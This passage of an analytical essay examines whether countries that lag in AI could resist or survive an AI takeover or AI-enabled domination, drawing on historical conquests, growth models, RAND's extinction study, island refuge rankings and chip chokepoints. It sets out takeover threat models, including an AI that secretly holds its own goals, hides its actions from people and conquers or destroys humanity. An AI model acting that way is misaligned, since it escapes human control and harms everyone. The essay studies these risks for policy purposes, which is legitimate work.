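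Disease is the main rival explanation. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and a plague was devastating the Inca empire when Pizarro arrived. After readers pressed him on this, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. His best evidence is Afonso, who had no help from plague and sometimes faced enemies with more cannons than he had. But Afonso wanted ports, not whole empires, and he didn't get all of them. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea. Afonso's career shows that a small force can seize valuable points without an epidemic, but not that Cortés could have conquered Mexico without one.

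The conquests were also slower than they look. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. In the meantime, the Spanish ruled mostly through local elites and existing systems of tribute, because they had too few people to replace either.

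Kokotajlo says he isn't a historian, and three conquests can't establish how often such attempts succeed. But they make one kind of AI takeover easier to imagine. He suggests that people with AI advisers could win a war against people without them, and that the advisers could end up as the real rulers. This could happen even in a country that hadn't adopted AI. If it had a civil war, one side might accept drones and battle plans from abroad, as the Aztecs' enemies accepted help from Cortés.

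### Rifles, quinine and two countries that held out

In the nineteenth century the technological gap was much wider. Malaria had kept most European armies near the coasts of tropical Africa until they brought quinine, which made it less deadly. They also brought steamboats, which could then carry soldiers up the rivers, and fast-loading rifles and machine guns, which let them defeat much larger armies.

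Ethiopia was an exception. Emperor Menelik II spent years buying modern rifles and artillery from European suppliers, including Italy, and in 1896 his army used them to defeat an Italian invasion at Adwa. Ethiopia was still far behind Italy in railways, factories and almost everything else, but it had closed the gap in the weapons that mattered most on the battlefield. It could do so because rival European powers had reasons to sell. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, and occupied the country.

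A country that lags in AI might try to buy good cyberdefence and drone defence without automating its economy. If several leading powers were competing for influence, one of them would probably sell it these defences. But if a single government or AI controlled the best systems, nobody else could offer anything as good.

Afghanistan held out in a different way. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States could each capture Kabul, but none could build a lasting local government with the soldiers and money it was willing to commit. Britain took the city in 1839, but an uprising forced its garrison to retreat in 1842, and almost nobody survived the march. Soviet troops left in 1989 after nine years, and American troops left in 2021 after twenty. The Afghans also had foreign help, including American missiles in the 1980s.

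This kind of resistance works against a government because it has to explain dead soldiers to voters or families and needs local police and clerks. An AI with enough robots would have neither problem, and one that didn't care whether the population survived would have no reason to govern it at all. Until it had those robots, it would have the same trouble as the British.

### Why a shorter lag can matter more

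Suppose a country always repeats what the leader did L years earlier, and the leader's output grows at a rate g each year. The leader's output is then larger by a factor of:

gap = (1 + g)^L

The rates in this table are illustrations, not forecasts. The last column gives the lag that would produce the same gap as a 42-year lag at 2% growth, which is close to the historical experience.

| Leader's growth per year | Gap with a 2-year lag | Gap with a 10-year lag | Lag that leaves a 2.3-fold gap |
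|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.04-fold | 1.2-fold | 42 years |
| 10% | 1.2-fold | 2.6-fold | 8.7 years |
| 30% | 1.7-fold | 14-fold | 3.2 years |
| 100% | 4-fold | 1,024-fold | 1.2 years |

Adoption lags have shortened from decades to a few years, but at 30% growth, a three-year delay would put a country as far behind as a 42-year delay did in the past. The formula also assumes that the lagging country eventually uses each technology as heavily as the leader did, so it understates the gap for countries that don't.

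How much this matters depends on how fast AI makes the leaders grow. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper, examines whether AI will cause a second "Great Divergence" like the one that followed the Industrial Revolution. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) says the paper mainly aims to document the growing divide between rich countries that can afford to invest in AI and developing countries that may fall behind. Rich countries can lag too. According to the paper, private AI investment between 2013 and 2024 was more than $470 billion in the United States and roughly $50 billion in the European Union.

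The Council of Economic Advisers collects estimates of AI's effect on output that run from about 1% to more than 45%. Most are one-off gains spread over about a decade, such as Goldman Sachs's 7%. A country that missed that gain completely would end up less than 7% poorer than those that got it, which would hardly make it easy to conquer. The highest figure, from a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, is instead an annual growth rate of 45% in a world where AI can do every human task. At that rate, a ten-year lag would leave a 41-fold gap in output. The Council treats AI of that kind as mostly outside its scope, so its paper largely leaves out the case in which a second divergence would be most extreme.

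### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In that case growth might also keep accelerating. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could then gain a "decisive strategic advantage" through economic growth alone. Nick Bostrom uses that term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, which people usually imagine as a military lead.

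His first argument starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. An economy with AGI could spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with a formula in which Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth:

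output = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

If two countries have outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.1 per year, then after two and a half years the larger economy has grown to 4 and the smaller to 1.33, so a twofold lead has become threefold. The lead is sixfold after four years and elevenfold after four and a half. With ordinary growth at equal rates, it would have stayed twofold. The formula gives the larger country infinite output after five years, so it can describe only a period before growth runs into physical limits. Davidson also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

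Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away. If two countries trade freely, they grow more like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could pull away. He finds it plausible that a country could reach that share, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

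The leader would also need other countries' products, such as the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader whose economy doubled every year could recover quickly, and it might threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that other countries would copy the leader. Copying a technology is easier than discovering it, because a competitor who can buy a robot can take it apart. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computing, helped others build similar models. AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. If an American AI taught a German factory to build better robots,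 those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

The spread of technology stops a leader from pulling away, so the slower the spread, the less the leader has to do to keep its advantage. This is a serious problem for the argument that slow spread protects people. The leader's advantage depends on how quickly its strongest rivals catch up, so a three-year delay in Germany or Japan could help the leader a great deal.

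Copying might also be too slow even if nobody obstructs it. If AI researchers in the leading country worked a hundred times as fast as people, a six-month lead would equal about fifty years of ordinary progress. Human engineers elsewhere would still need months to take a new machine apart and understand it, and by then it would be obsolete. Engineers with nearly equal AI could copy much faster, because AI speeds up imitation as well as invention. Much therefore depends on whether the second-placed country gets comparable AI within months or years.

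A larger economy doesn't automatically give a country control over others. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and perhaps a thousand times as large as North Korea's, but the United States can't dictate to either country because both have nuclear weapons. A country whose economy kept doubling might eventually develop a way to destroy or intercept those weapons. Until then, lagging countries with nuclear weapons would be much safer than those without them, but very few countries with low AI use have them.

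Davidson's second argument concerns unclaimed resources, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If one country used a temporary lead to claim most of the rest, other countries might never match its wealth, even after they caught up technologically. He isn't sure that a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of these resources. But even a proportional share could make a lead permanent, because a country with 90% of world output when the claiming started would keep that share.

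Joining the winning bloc wouldn't make a small country safe. Davidson observes that if 51 of 100 equal members could leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. The 51 might refuse to leave the others behind for that reason, or they might trust a shared ideology or a binding agreement to hold them together. A country that contributed little to the bloc would have the most reason to worry.

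### RAND's model of a lead that grows

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, turned these ideas into a simulation. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, follows a leading bloc and a lagging one through the gaps between them in AI quality (x), in how widely they use AI (z), in hardware (h) and in income (y). After an initial head start, which fades away, the gaps change as follows:

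- Change in quality gap = λx·x + β·(the smaller of z and h)
- Change in use gap = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h, when z is larger)
- Change in hardware gap = μ·y + λh·h

Each λ is the rate at which a gap would change if the other gaps did not affect it. A λx of −0.14, for example, means that copying would close half of the quality gap in about five years. The other terms describe how the gaps affect one another. Developers learn from wider use how to improve their AI (β), better AI attracts more users (ρ), a shortage of hardware limits use (τ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). Some runs include a fourth gap, in ordinary capital such as factories, which widens slowly as the leader invests its extra income.

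The model has two regimes. In one, copying wins and the lead fades. In the other, which Sytsma calls decisive economic advantage, the connections between the gaps win and the lead keeps growing. When hardware is plentiful and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, the lead grows if:

β·ρ > λx·λz

Sytsma gives an example in which copying is fast, with λx and λz both at −0.2, but the lead still grows because β and ρ are both 0.9. The product βρ is 0.81, while λxλz is 0.04. In another example, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both λs are −0.25. The countries converge because βρ is 0.005, while λxλz is about 0.06. When hardware is scarce, income can create a similar feedback loop, because the leader earns more, buys more chips, uses more AI and improves it faster.

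Nobody knows the true values of β and ρ, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn evenly from wide ranges. The lead faded in 20–24% of them. It grew into a 100-fold income gap within twenty years in 39–62%, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. In the rest it grew more slowly, and after twenty years the leader was on average about 30% richer.

These shares aren't probabilities, and the ranges explain much of the result. Sytsma drew λx from between −0.3 and 0.5. A positive λx means that better AI speeds up its own improvement, which he calls an intelligence explosion, and with the ranges he chose it always makes the lead grow. Five-eighths of the range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs were certain to diverge before the computer started. Separating them from the others gives a clearer picture:

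| | Intelligence explosion | No intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Runs (approximate) | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Runs that reached a 100-fold gap | 1,942 (about 78%) | 82 (about 5%) |
| Median time to reach it | About 10 years | About 14.5 years |
| Strong "full-stack denial" prevented it | 11.5% of cases | 92.8% of cases |
| Strong "ecosystem containment" prevented it | 0.8% of cases | 19.3% of cases |

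The median times come from a shorter summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* for RAND's newsletter, which also reports that some explosions took only three years. The last two rows are tests of what the lagging bloc could do once the leader was already five times as rich. Full-stack denial means holding back the leader's research, chip supply and hardware investment together. Ecosystem containment means keeping the leader's AI out of other markets, for instance through standards and procurement rules.

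Early action works better because each loop multiplies the gap that already exists. A policy that could stop a twofold lead from growing may be too weak against a fivefold one, because the leader then has much more income to spend on hardware. According to the summary, weak measures taken early generally did better than strong ones taken late. With an intelligence explosion, strong full-stack denial worked about a quarter of the time if it began early and 11.5% of the time if it began at the fivefold gap. Acting early also means acting before anyone can be sure which regime the world is in. The lagging bloc in the model is strong enough to restrict the leader's chips, but Cambodia isn't, so it would depend on someone else acting in time.

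Sytsma assumes that AGI can fully replace human workers and reliably does what its operators want. The model therefore covers domination by people who control AI, but not the loss of control that *AI 2027* describes. It also measures income rather than military power. If the leading bloc's AI secretly had its own goals, the same loops would build an economy for the AI to take over, and the bloc's apparent success would give its leaders little reason to stop.

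### Seizing one state first

Davidson emphasised that a democracy would struggle to stop its own companies from selling technology abroad. A small group that seized power in the leading country wouldn't face that obstacle. Forethought describes how AI could help such a group take control and keep it. If obedient AI systems did most of the work of the government and the economy, few soldiers or officials would be left to refuse orders. The group could then forbid the exports that help other countries catch up, even if this made its own country poorer for a time.

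The group would have to control the AI systems that the state relied on, use them to replace or overrule officials who resisted, and then keep the technology inside the country. People in other countries would be involved only in the last stage, when the group used the country's lead against the rest of the world. As in *AI 2027*, countries that hardly used AI could therefore lose control of their future because others had adopted it.

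This route still takes time. The new rulers would have to keep control at home, deter other nuclear powers and grow faster than a coalition against them. The coalition would probably include the old government's allies, some of which make parts that the leading country needs. If these countries acted within the first year or two, they might have a good chance, for the same reason that early action helps in Sytsma's model.

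A company could try something similar without a coup, but Davidson thinks it unlikely to succeed. It would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more than half of the world's roughly $400 trillion of physical capital. If it started with $1 trillion of self-replicating machines that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson expects the first such machines to take about a year to double, so the same growth would take about nine years, giving rivals and governments plenty of time to respond. He later added that the company would be more likely to succeed if it started building after its AI had improved itself a great deal.

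### What lagging countries can bargain with

Lagging countries may still have things that the leaders want. Anton Leicht discusses these in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay in Asterisk about countries without their own frontier AI. He assumes that AI keeps advancing quickly and that American developers take most of the gains. Other countries might then keep getting richer in absolute terms, but their share of the world economy and their influence over it would shrink. In Bales's terms, they would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

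Leicht cites events from 2026 as evidence that countries can't take access to AI models for granted. In April, Anthropic first offered its Mythos model to a limited group that included no foreign companies or governments, and Washington intervened when Anthropic wanted to expand the group. By late May, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start. Later, the US government used its export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic and effectively cut off global access to the Claude Fable 5 model. Two months may not matter much to a hospital, but Leicht thinks even a small lead could be decisive in hacking or financial trading, where one AI works directly against another.

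He sees several things that other countries can offer in return for access:

- **Sites and electricity for data centres.** American developers are short of both, and a government that hosts their servers could ask for guaranteed use of the models that run on them. Breaking the deal would cost the developer hardware it had already paid for.
- **Military bases and key exports.** Countries that already have these could use them to get access without building anything.
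- **Equipment for making chips.** The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan all supply parts of the process that AI companies can't yet replace.
- **Skilled manufacturing.** AI can design a robot or a medicine, but someone has to produce it. Leicht mentions the factories of Germany, Italy and Japan, and India's biotechnology industry.

He thinks countries should use these assets to get closer to American AI, and he warns them against shutting it out and building second-best versions. A protected company that uses weaker AI would fall behind its foreign competitors and then need more protection. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later returned to world markets, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time, while a country that stayed out of an AI boom would be growing more slowly.

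The advice makes sense if the main danger is being left behind, but it is much riskier if the danger is a takeover. Leicht accepts that following it means deep and lasting dependence on foreign technology. A country that did so would have a stake in the leader's success and be less able to refuse the leader's demands. The country would be just as dependent if a small group, or the AI itself, took control in Washington.

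Leicht writes mainly for rich countries outside the United States and China. He says that low- and middle-income countries usually have no strategically vital assets to trade. Some have copper or cheap electricity, and a few have useful harbours, but others, such as Burundi, currently have little that AI companies need. Even the better assets will lose their value once a leader can make its own chipmaking machines or staff its own factories with robots. Countries with those assets will get the best terms while the leader still depends on them. An AI that had taken over would also bargain with these countries only until it could do without them.

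## Whether places with little technology could be refuges

A country with nothing the technological leaders want might hope to be left alone. It would be a refuge if its people survived a catastrophe that killed most of humanity. Researchers have been looking for such places for years, mostly with nuclear war and pandemics in mind.

A refuge could secure survival, recovery or continued self-rule. A valley where 2,000 farmers outlived a plague would secure survival. Recovery would also require seed, tools and people who know how to make steel or vaccines. Self-rule would require that the farmers could refuse orders from whoever controlled the rest of the world.

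### Low adoption and isolation

*Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) stresses that a refuge needs isolation and self-sufficiency. A place with very little technology can have neither. Kinshasa has more than 15 million people, most of them poor, but their food arrives by road and river, and an infection arriving through the airport could cross the city in weeks. Iceland is isolated by hundreds of kilometres of ocean, even though 99% of its people use the internet.

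Covid-19 showed how easily a place that detects few of its infections can be mistaken for a refuge. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) compares official case counts with modelled estimates of infections. By January 2022, Nigeria had reported 122 cases per 100,000 people and New Zealand 307, but the estimates were about 76,000 infections per 100,000 people in Nigeria and 632 in New Zealand.

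Poor places can isolate themselves. One Health Aotearoa (2017) notes that closing borders protected some islands during the 1918 influenza pandemic. American Samoa made ships wait in quarantine, and nobody there died of the disease. In neighbouring Western Samoa, officials let sick passengers from an Auckland steamer land, and about a fifth of the population died.

Places with land borders can also be refuges. Baum and Adams describe how China and Western Australia kept Covid-19 rare for about two years, despite their land borders, while continuing to trade. Baum and Adams attribute this to central control, social cohesion and a strong wish to keep the virus out. The more infectious Omicron variant then made the policy much harder to sustain. Western Australia, by then largely vaccinated, reopened in March 2022, and a strict lockdown in Shanghai caused food shortages.

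### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes the work behind RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), which he wrote with Lathrop and Moon. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

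The hypothesis held up for nuclear war. The team thought some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. The explosions would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

The team considered disease a plausible extinction threat. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team concluded that engineered pathogens could probably come closer to killing everyone. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves when they heard about the outbreak, because the AI would have to reach them too.

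The team also thought people could survive if an AI sped up ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving towards the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

So the hypothesis failed for two of the three threats, although Vermeer stresses that either attack would be immensely difficult. The AI would need four things:

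- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing until it succeeded
- the ability to keep going without people to support it

A country that hardly uses AI can do little about any of these unless it owns the weapons or factories concerned, but it can be hard to reach.

ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, also finds that most known threats would be unlikely to kill everyone on their own, and calls total extinction "a very high bar" even for several at once. The experts he cites disagree widely about engineered disease. Two call extinction from it extremely unlikely, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance at 1 in 30 this century. There are no past cases to check either judgement against.

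### How few people could start again

If the disease killed 99.99% of people everywhere, the 800,000 survivors would be spread thinly across the world. New Zealand would have about 500 and Iceland about 40. They would be scattered among empty towns and might avoid one another for fear of infection.

Biologists call the smallest group likely to last for a given time a minimum viable population. A common rule of thumb, which *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* summarises, is that a species needs an effective population of 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term and 500 to last in the long term. Effective population is a genetic measure, roughly the number of individuals who would be enough if all of them bred equally. It averages about a tenth of the actual number, so the rule implies:

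- Short term: 50 ÷ 0.1 = 500 individuals
- Long term: 500 ÷ 0.1 = 5,000 individuals

Some other estimates are higher than these and some are lower. The same paper cites an average estimate of 7,316 adults across 102 populations of vertebrates, and the ecologist Corey Bradshaw warns that a species is likely to go extinct once it drops below several thousand. The anthropologist Cameron Smith told Live Science that a few hundred people could probably survive for many centuries, as some small human groups have.

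Part of the disagreement is about how long a very small population can survive. *Inevitable fates?* (2026) documents species that have been recovering from tiny numbers for decades, some for more than 50 years, but conservationists were managing them, and the damage from inbreeding may show up later. A genetic study reported by Little (2023) estimated that humanity's ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals and stayed there for over 100,000 years, though other geneticists have questioned the method.

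A few thousand people living together would probably have enough genetic diversity to sustain a population over the long term, and a few hundred might. New Zealand has about a thousand times the larger number, so if it kept a disease out completely, low genetic diversity would be a minor concern. But these thresholds only cover whether a population could keep reproducing. Nobody has a comparable figure for how many people it takes to keep a power station or a hospital running without spare parts from abroad.

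### Survivors without power

In its reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory objects that a more intelligent AI needn't limit itself to the three methods RAND's team could think of. Its main argument is that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. An AI that gained control in the same way could bring about extinction later, by any means and however slowly.

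A commenter objected that this unfairly changes the question, since RAND had deliberately studied extinction and not control. That is a fair defence of RAND, because its finding about nuclear war could still be right even though the survivors might live under an AI. But the finding isn't reassuring about takeover, which 800,000 people living in mountain valleys couldn't prevent.

Rotterdam is a weaker example than it looks, because German troops were already deep inside the Netherlands when the bombs fell, and Germany then needed soldiers and Dutch officials to hold the country for five years. The Dutch government escaped to London and returned in 1945. London could serve as a refuge because Britain was still fighting and had powerful allies. After a global takeover, there would be no outside power left to send an army.

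The Observatory's point about time is stronger. If an AI had a 1% chance each year of finding and destroying a hidden community, the community would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. An AI that saw no threat in a few thousand farmers might never look for them, but their survival would then depend on its indifference.

A community that stayed out of reach for ten years might also outlast an AI that couldn't repair its own power stations. Isolation is therefore most useful against an AI that attacks before it can keep itself running without people.

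### Which islands rank highest

Most work on refuges concerns disasters that end. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, by the public health researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2020), ranks 20 island states by how well they could survive such a disaster and help to rebuild. All 20 have more than 250,000 people and no land borders, and the ranking uses nine measures of their location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, followed closely by New Zealand and then Iceland. Boyd and Wilson said the best performers were rich, somewhat remote, and self-sufficient in food or energy, according to IFLScience's *If Disease X Hits, Study Suggests This Is Where Humanity Should Go*.

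*Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, a later version by Boyd and Wilson, combined 14 indices to score islands as refuges from 0 to 1. Australia got 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58. Covid-19 was a mild test of the ranking. According to estimates that Baum and Adams collected, those three had each lost fewer than 20 people per 100,000 by January 2022. The next seven islands in the ranking had lost between 56 and 340 per 100,000, and Trinidad and Tobago had a higher death rate than the United States.

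For a sudden loss of sunlight, such as a nuclear winter, Boyd and Wilson, in *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, started with food. They took 38 island nations, applied the crop losses that climate modellers expect after a very large nuclear war, and kept those that could still produce 2,200 kilocalories per person per day. Five passed. These figures are from a preprint, and Boyd and Wilson revised some of them slightly for publication:

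| Island nation | Kilocalories per person per day, normally | In a severe nuclear winter | Extra people it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |

They then compared the islands on 13 criteria: food, energy, communications, infrastructure, access to trade, manufacturing, social cohesion, social capital, political stability, defence, education, health security and population. Australia again came first and New Zealand second. A country scores higher if more of its people use the internet, it exports more manufactured goods or it spends more on its armed forces. Low technology therefore counts against a country, which makes sense if the aim is recovery.

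The best evidence that a place with little technology could be a refuge comes from Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 documents, suggests that people there could keep up traditional ways of life after a global catastrophe. The islands grow plenty of food, and much of their land is well above sea level. But they lack the infrastructure and manufacturing to sustain an industrial society without trade, so people might survive there without being able to rebuild much of the industrial economy.

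Jehn and colleagues found no place that would be resilient to every catastrophe they considered. Australia came up most often in the documents they reviewed, but the team, which includes Boyd, warns that a small group of researchers wrote many of the relevant papers and focused on Australia and New Zealand. Uruguay, for example, has many of the same strengths, but hardly anyone has studied it.

### What New Zealand would run out of

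New Zealand grows far more food than it eats, so Boyd and Wilson looked at what else could go wrong if shipping stopped. The country closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all its refined fuel. When they wrote, 1.2% of its vehicles were electric. Food travels almost entirely by road, so a fuel shortage could leave cities hungry even if farms had plenty of milk.

Spare parts would be the next problem. New Zealand imports tyre rubber, lubricating oil, valves, electronics and many chemicals, and often flies in foreign experts to repair essential machinery. Some large banks keep operational data on servers overseas. Boyd and Wilson think that one failure could lead to another until the country was farming much as people did in the eighteenth century. They disagree with Ord, who wrote that it was hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't keep most of its technology and institutions.

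Jehn and colleagues are a little more hopeful about farming, because New Zealand makes its own nitrogen fertiliser and its soils hold enough phosphorus for years or decades. They still expect New Zealand and Australia to struggle without imported medicine and fuel. New Zealand's remoteness would help it in a pandemic, but it would also make the country one of the last places a surviving ship could supply.

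Boyd and Wilson suggest that a country can reduce these weaknesses by stockpiling parts and seed, running farm machinery on biofuel or electricity, and keeping its domestic internet working when international links fail. These measures would also help a country hold out longer against an AI, but nobody designed them for an opponent that could notice the stockpiles and attack them.

### Two places against five routes of harm

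New Zealand is a rich, remote island state that uses a lot of technology. The farming areas of southern Chad are far from any coast and have poor roads, and most households there grow food by hand, with little fertiliser and no grid electricity. How each place would fare depends on what an attacker did.

Distance doesn't protect New Zealand from a cyberattack, which would arrive through its internet cables. The country could disconnect itself, but its banks would then lose access to the data they keep abroad. Southern Chad is much safer because it uses little technology. Jehn and colleagues report that regions with few agricultural inputs should keep up their present harvests even if infrastructure collapses worldwide. Phones and mobile payments might fail in southern Chad, which would hurt traders, but farmers could still grow sorghum. An equally remote place with a modern grid would be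 less safe, unless its engineers could switch the grid to manual control as Ukraine's did after Russian cyberattacks.

A **pandemic** is the route that isolation can block. Jehn and colleagues cite a comparison of deaths in 2020 and 2021, in which places that tried to exclude or eliminate Covid-19 had 2.1 fewer deaths than normal per 100,000 people, while other places had 166.5 more. New Zealand was in the successful group. Southern Chad couldn't easily do the same, because herders and traders cross its land borders on foot and the state has few officials to stop them. African countries also score badly on health security. Scattered villages might get an infection later than a city would, and some might escape it.

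Neither place has faced an attacker that would release a disease again if the first attempt failed. New Zealand would have to keep its border closed for as long as the AI kept trying. Meanwhile the country would run short of diesel, and every tanker it let in could bring the disease. People who have avoided a disease also have no immunity to it. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas, who had been protected by an ocean until 1492.

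**Economic domination.** Isolation makes New Zealand easier to coerce. It sells milk powder and buys fuel, so whoever controlled shipping could withhold trade until it gave in. Closing its own ports in protest would cut off the same trade. Families in southern Chad could manage without most trade, though not without medicines. But the region has oil fields, and the national government depends largely on the revenue. A foreign oil buyer could gain power over that government, and through it over the villages, without selling the villagers anything.

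The sea between New Zealand and Australia is more than 1,500 kilometres wide, which would seriously hinder an army that needs ships but hinder long-range drones much less. Southern Chad's roads would slow trucks but not aircraft, and the region has almost nothing to shoot aircraft down with. Remoteness protects both places from physical attack mainly because reaching them takes a lot of resources and holding them matters little. An attacker short of machines would probably leave them until later, but one whose robot factories doubled their output every year would soon have enough machines to reach them.

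Isolation would not protect a place from a change to the climate, although location affects how bad the change would be. The ocean would make a nuclear winter milder in New Zealand, where *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* puts crop losses at 8% to 61%. Southern Chad would be better off than Europe if the world cooled, because it is already hot, but a failure of the rains could ruin its harvest. Warming would harm southern Chad much more than New Zealand, because sub-Saharan Africa is already among the regions most exposed to extreme heat. In RAND's worst case, where an AI releases potent greenhouse gases that spread through the whole atmosphere, neither place would be habitable.

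## Chokepoints in chips, data centres and cables

People who can't hide from an AI might still survive if somebody else switched it off. This is conceivable because a few countries hold most of the chips used for advanced AI, and even fewer can make new ones. But whoever controls those places can also decide who gets to use AI, and most governments have no say in that.

### Where the chips are

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which includes the chips China makes for itself, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies also run data centres abroad, so their 71% is not all part of the 72% in the United States.

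Much of this hardware sits in a small number of very large sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database built from satellite images and permits, covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. The largest is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. A government that wanted to stop that 44% would need to reach only these 86 sites, which researchers have already located from public information.

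ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that Oxford researchers found AI chips in 132 of the world's 225 public cloud regions, which are clusters of large, linked data centres. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had the hardware to train models. About 160 countries had no AI chips in public cloud regions, though the count leaves out private and government machines. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that building a data centre locally does little for a country's independence if a foreign company runs it.

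The supply of new chips is even more concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers all kinds of chips, and TSMC's share of the most advanced AI processors is higher. TSMC depends on ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. AI processors also need specialised fast memory, which comes almost entirely from two South Korean companies and one American company. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) describes continued shortages in the advanced processes used for AI chips, so other factories couldn't quickly make up for one that closed.

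China has tried hardest to get round these suppliers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American designer Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Smuggling has helped China more. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of these chips may have come through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. American export controls have made chips scarcer and more expensive in China, but large numbers still get in.

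### What each closure would stop

| What someone closes | What stops | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Exports of ASML's machines and spare parts | New advanced chip factories, and eventually production at the old ones | Months to years |
| TSMC's factories in Taiwan | Most new AI chips | Weeks to months; chips already in use keep running |
| Power to a data centre | Everything running there | Seconds to days, depending on its backup generators |
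| A company's service to foreign customers | Those customers' use of its models | Minutes; open-weight models that people have downloaded keep working |
| Submarine cables | Most traffic between continents | At once; networks and data centres on each side keep working |

Closing a chip factory does nothing to the chips it has already sold. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate and no chips had worn out, chips from the past year would make up 60% of the total:

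1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6

If the chip factories had closed a year ago, the world would now have 40% of its present AI computing power. If they closed today, computing power would stay near its present level instead of growing 2.5-fold over the next year. The existing chips would wear out slowly. If, for illustration, a tenth of those still working failed each year, more than half would remain after six years, and more efficient ways of running AI would let each one do more than it does now. Restricting chip supply is therefore a good way to prevent a danger several years away, but it is too slow for an emergency, when only cutting the power supply works fast enough.

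### The off switch

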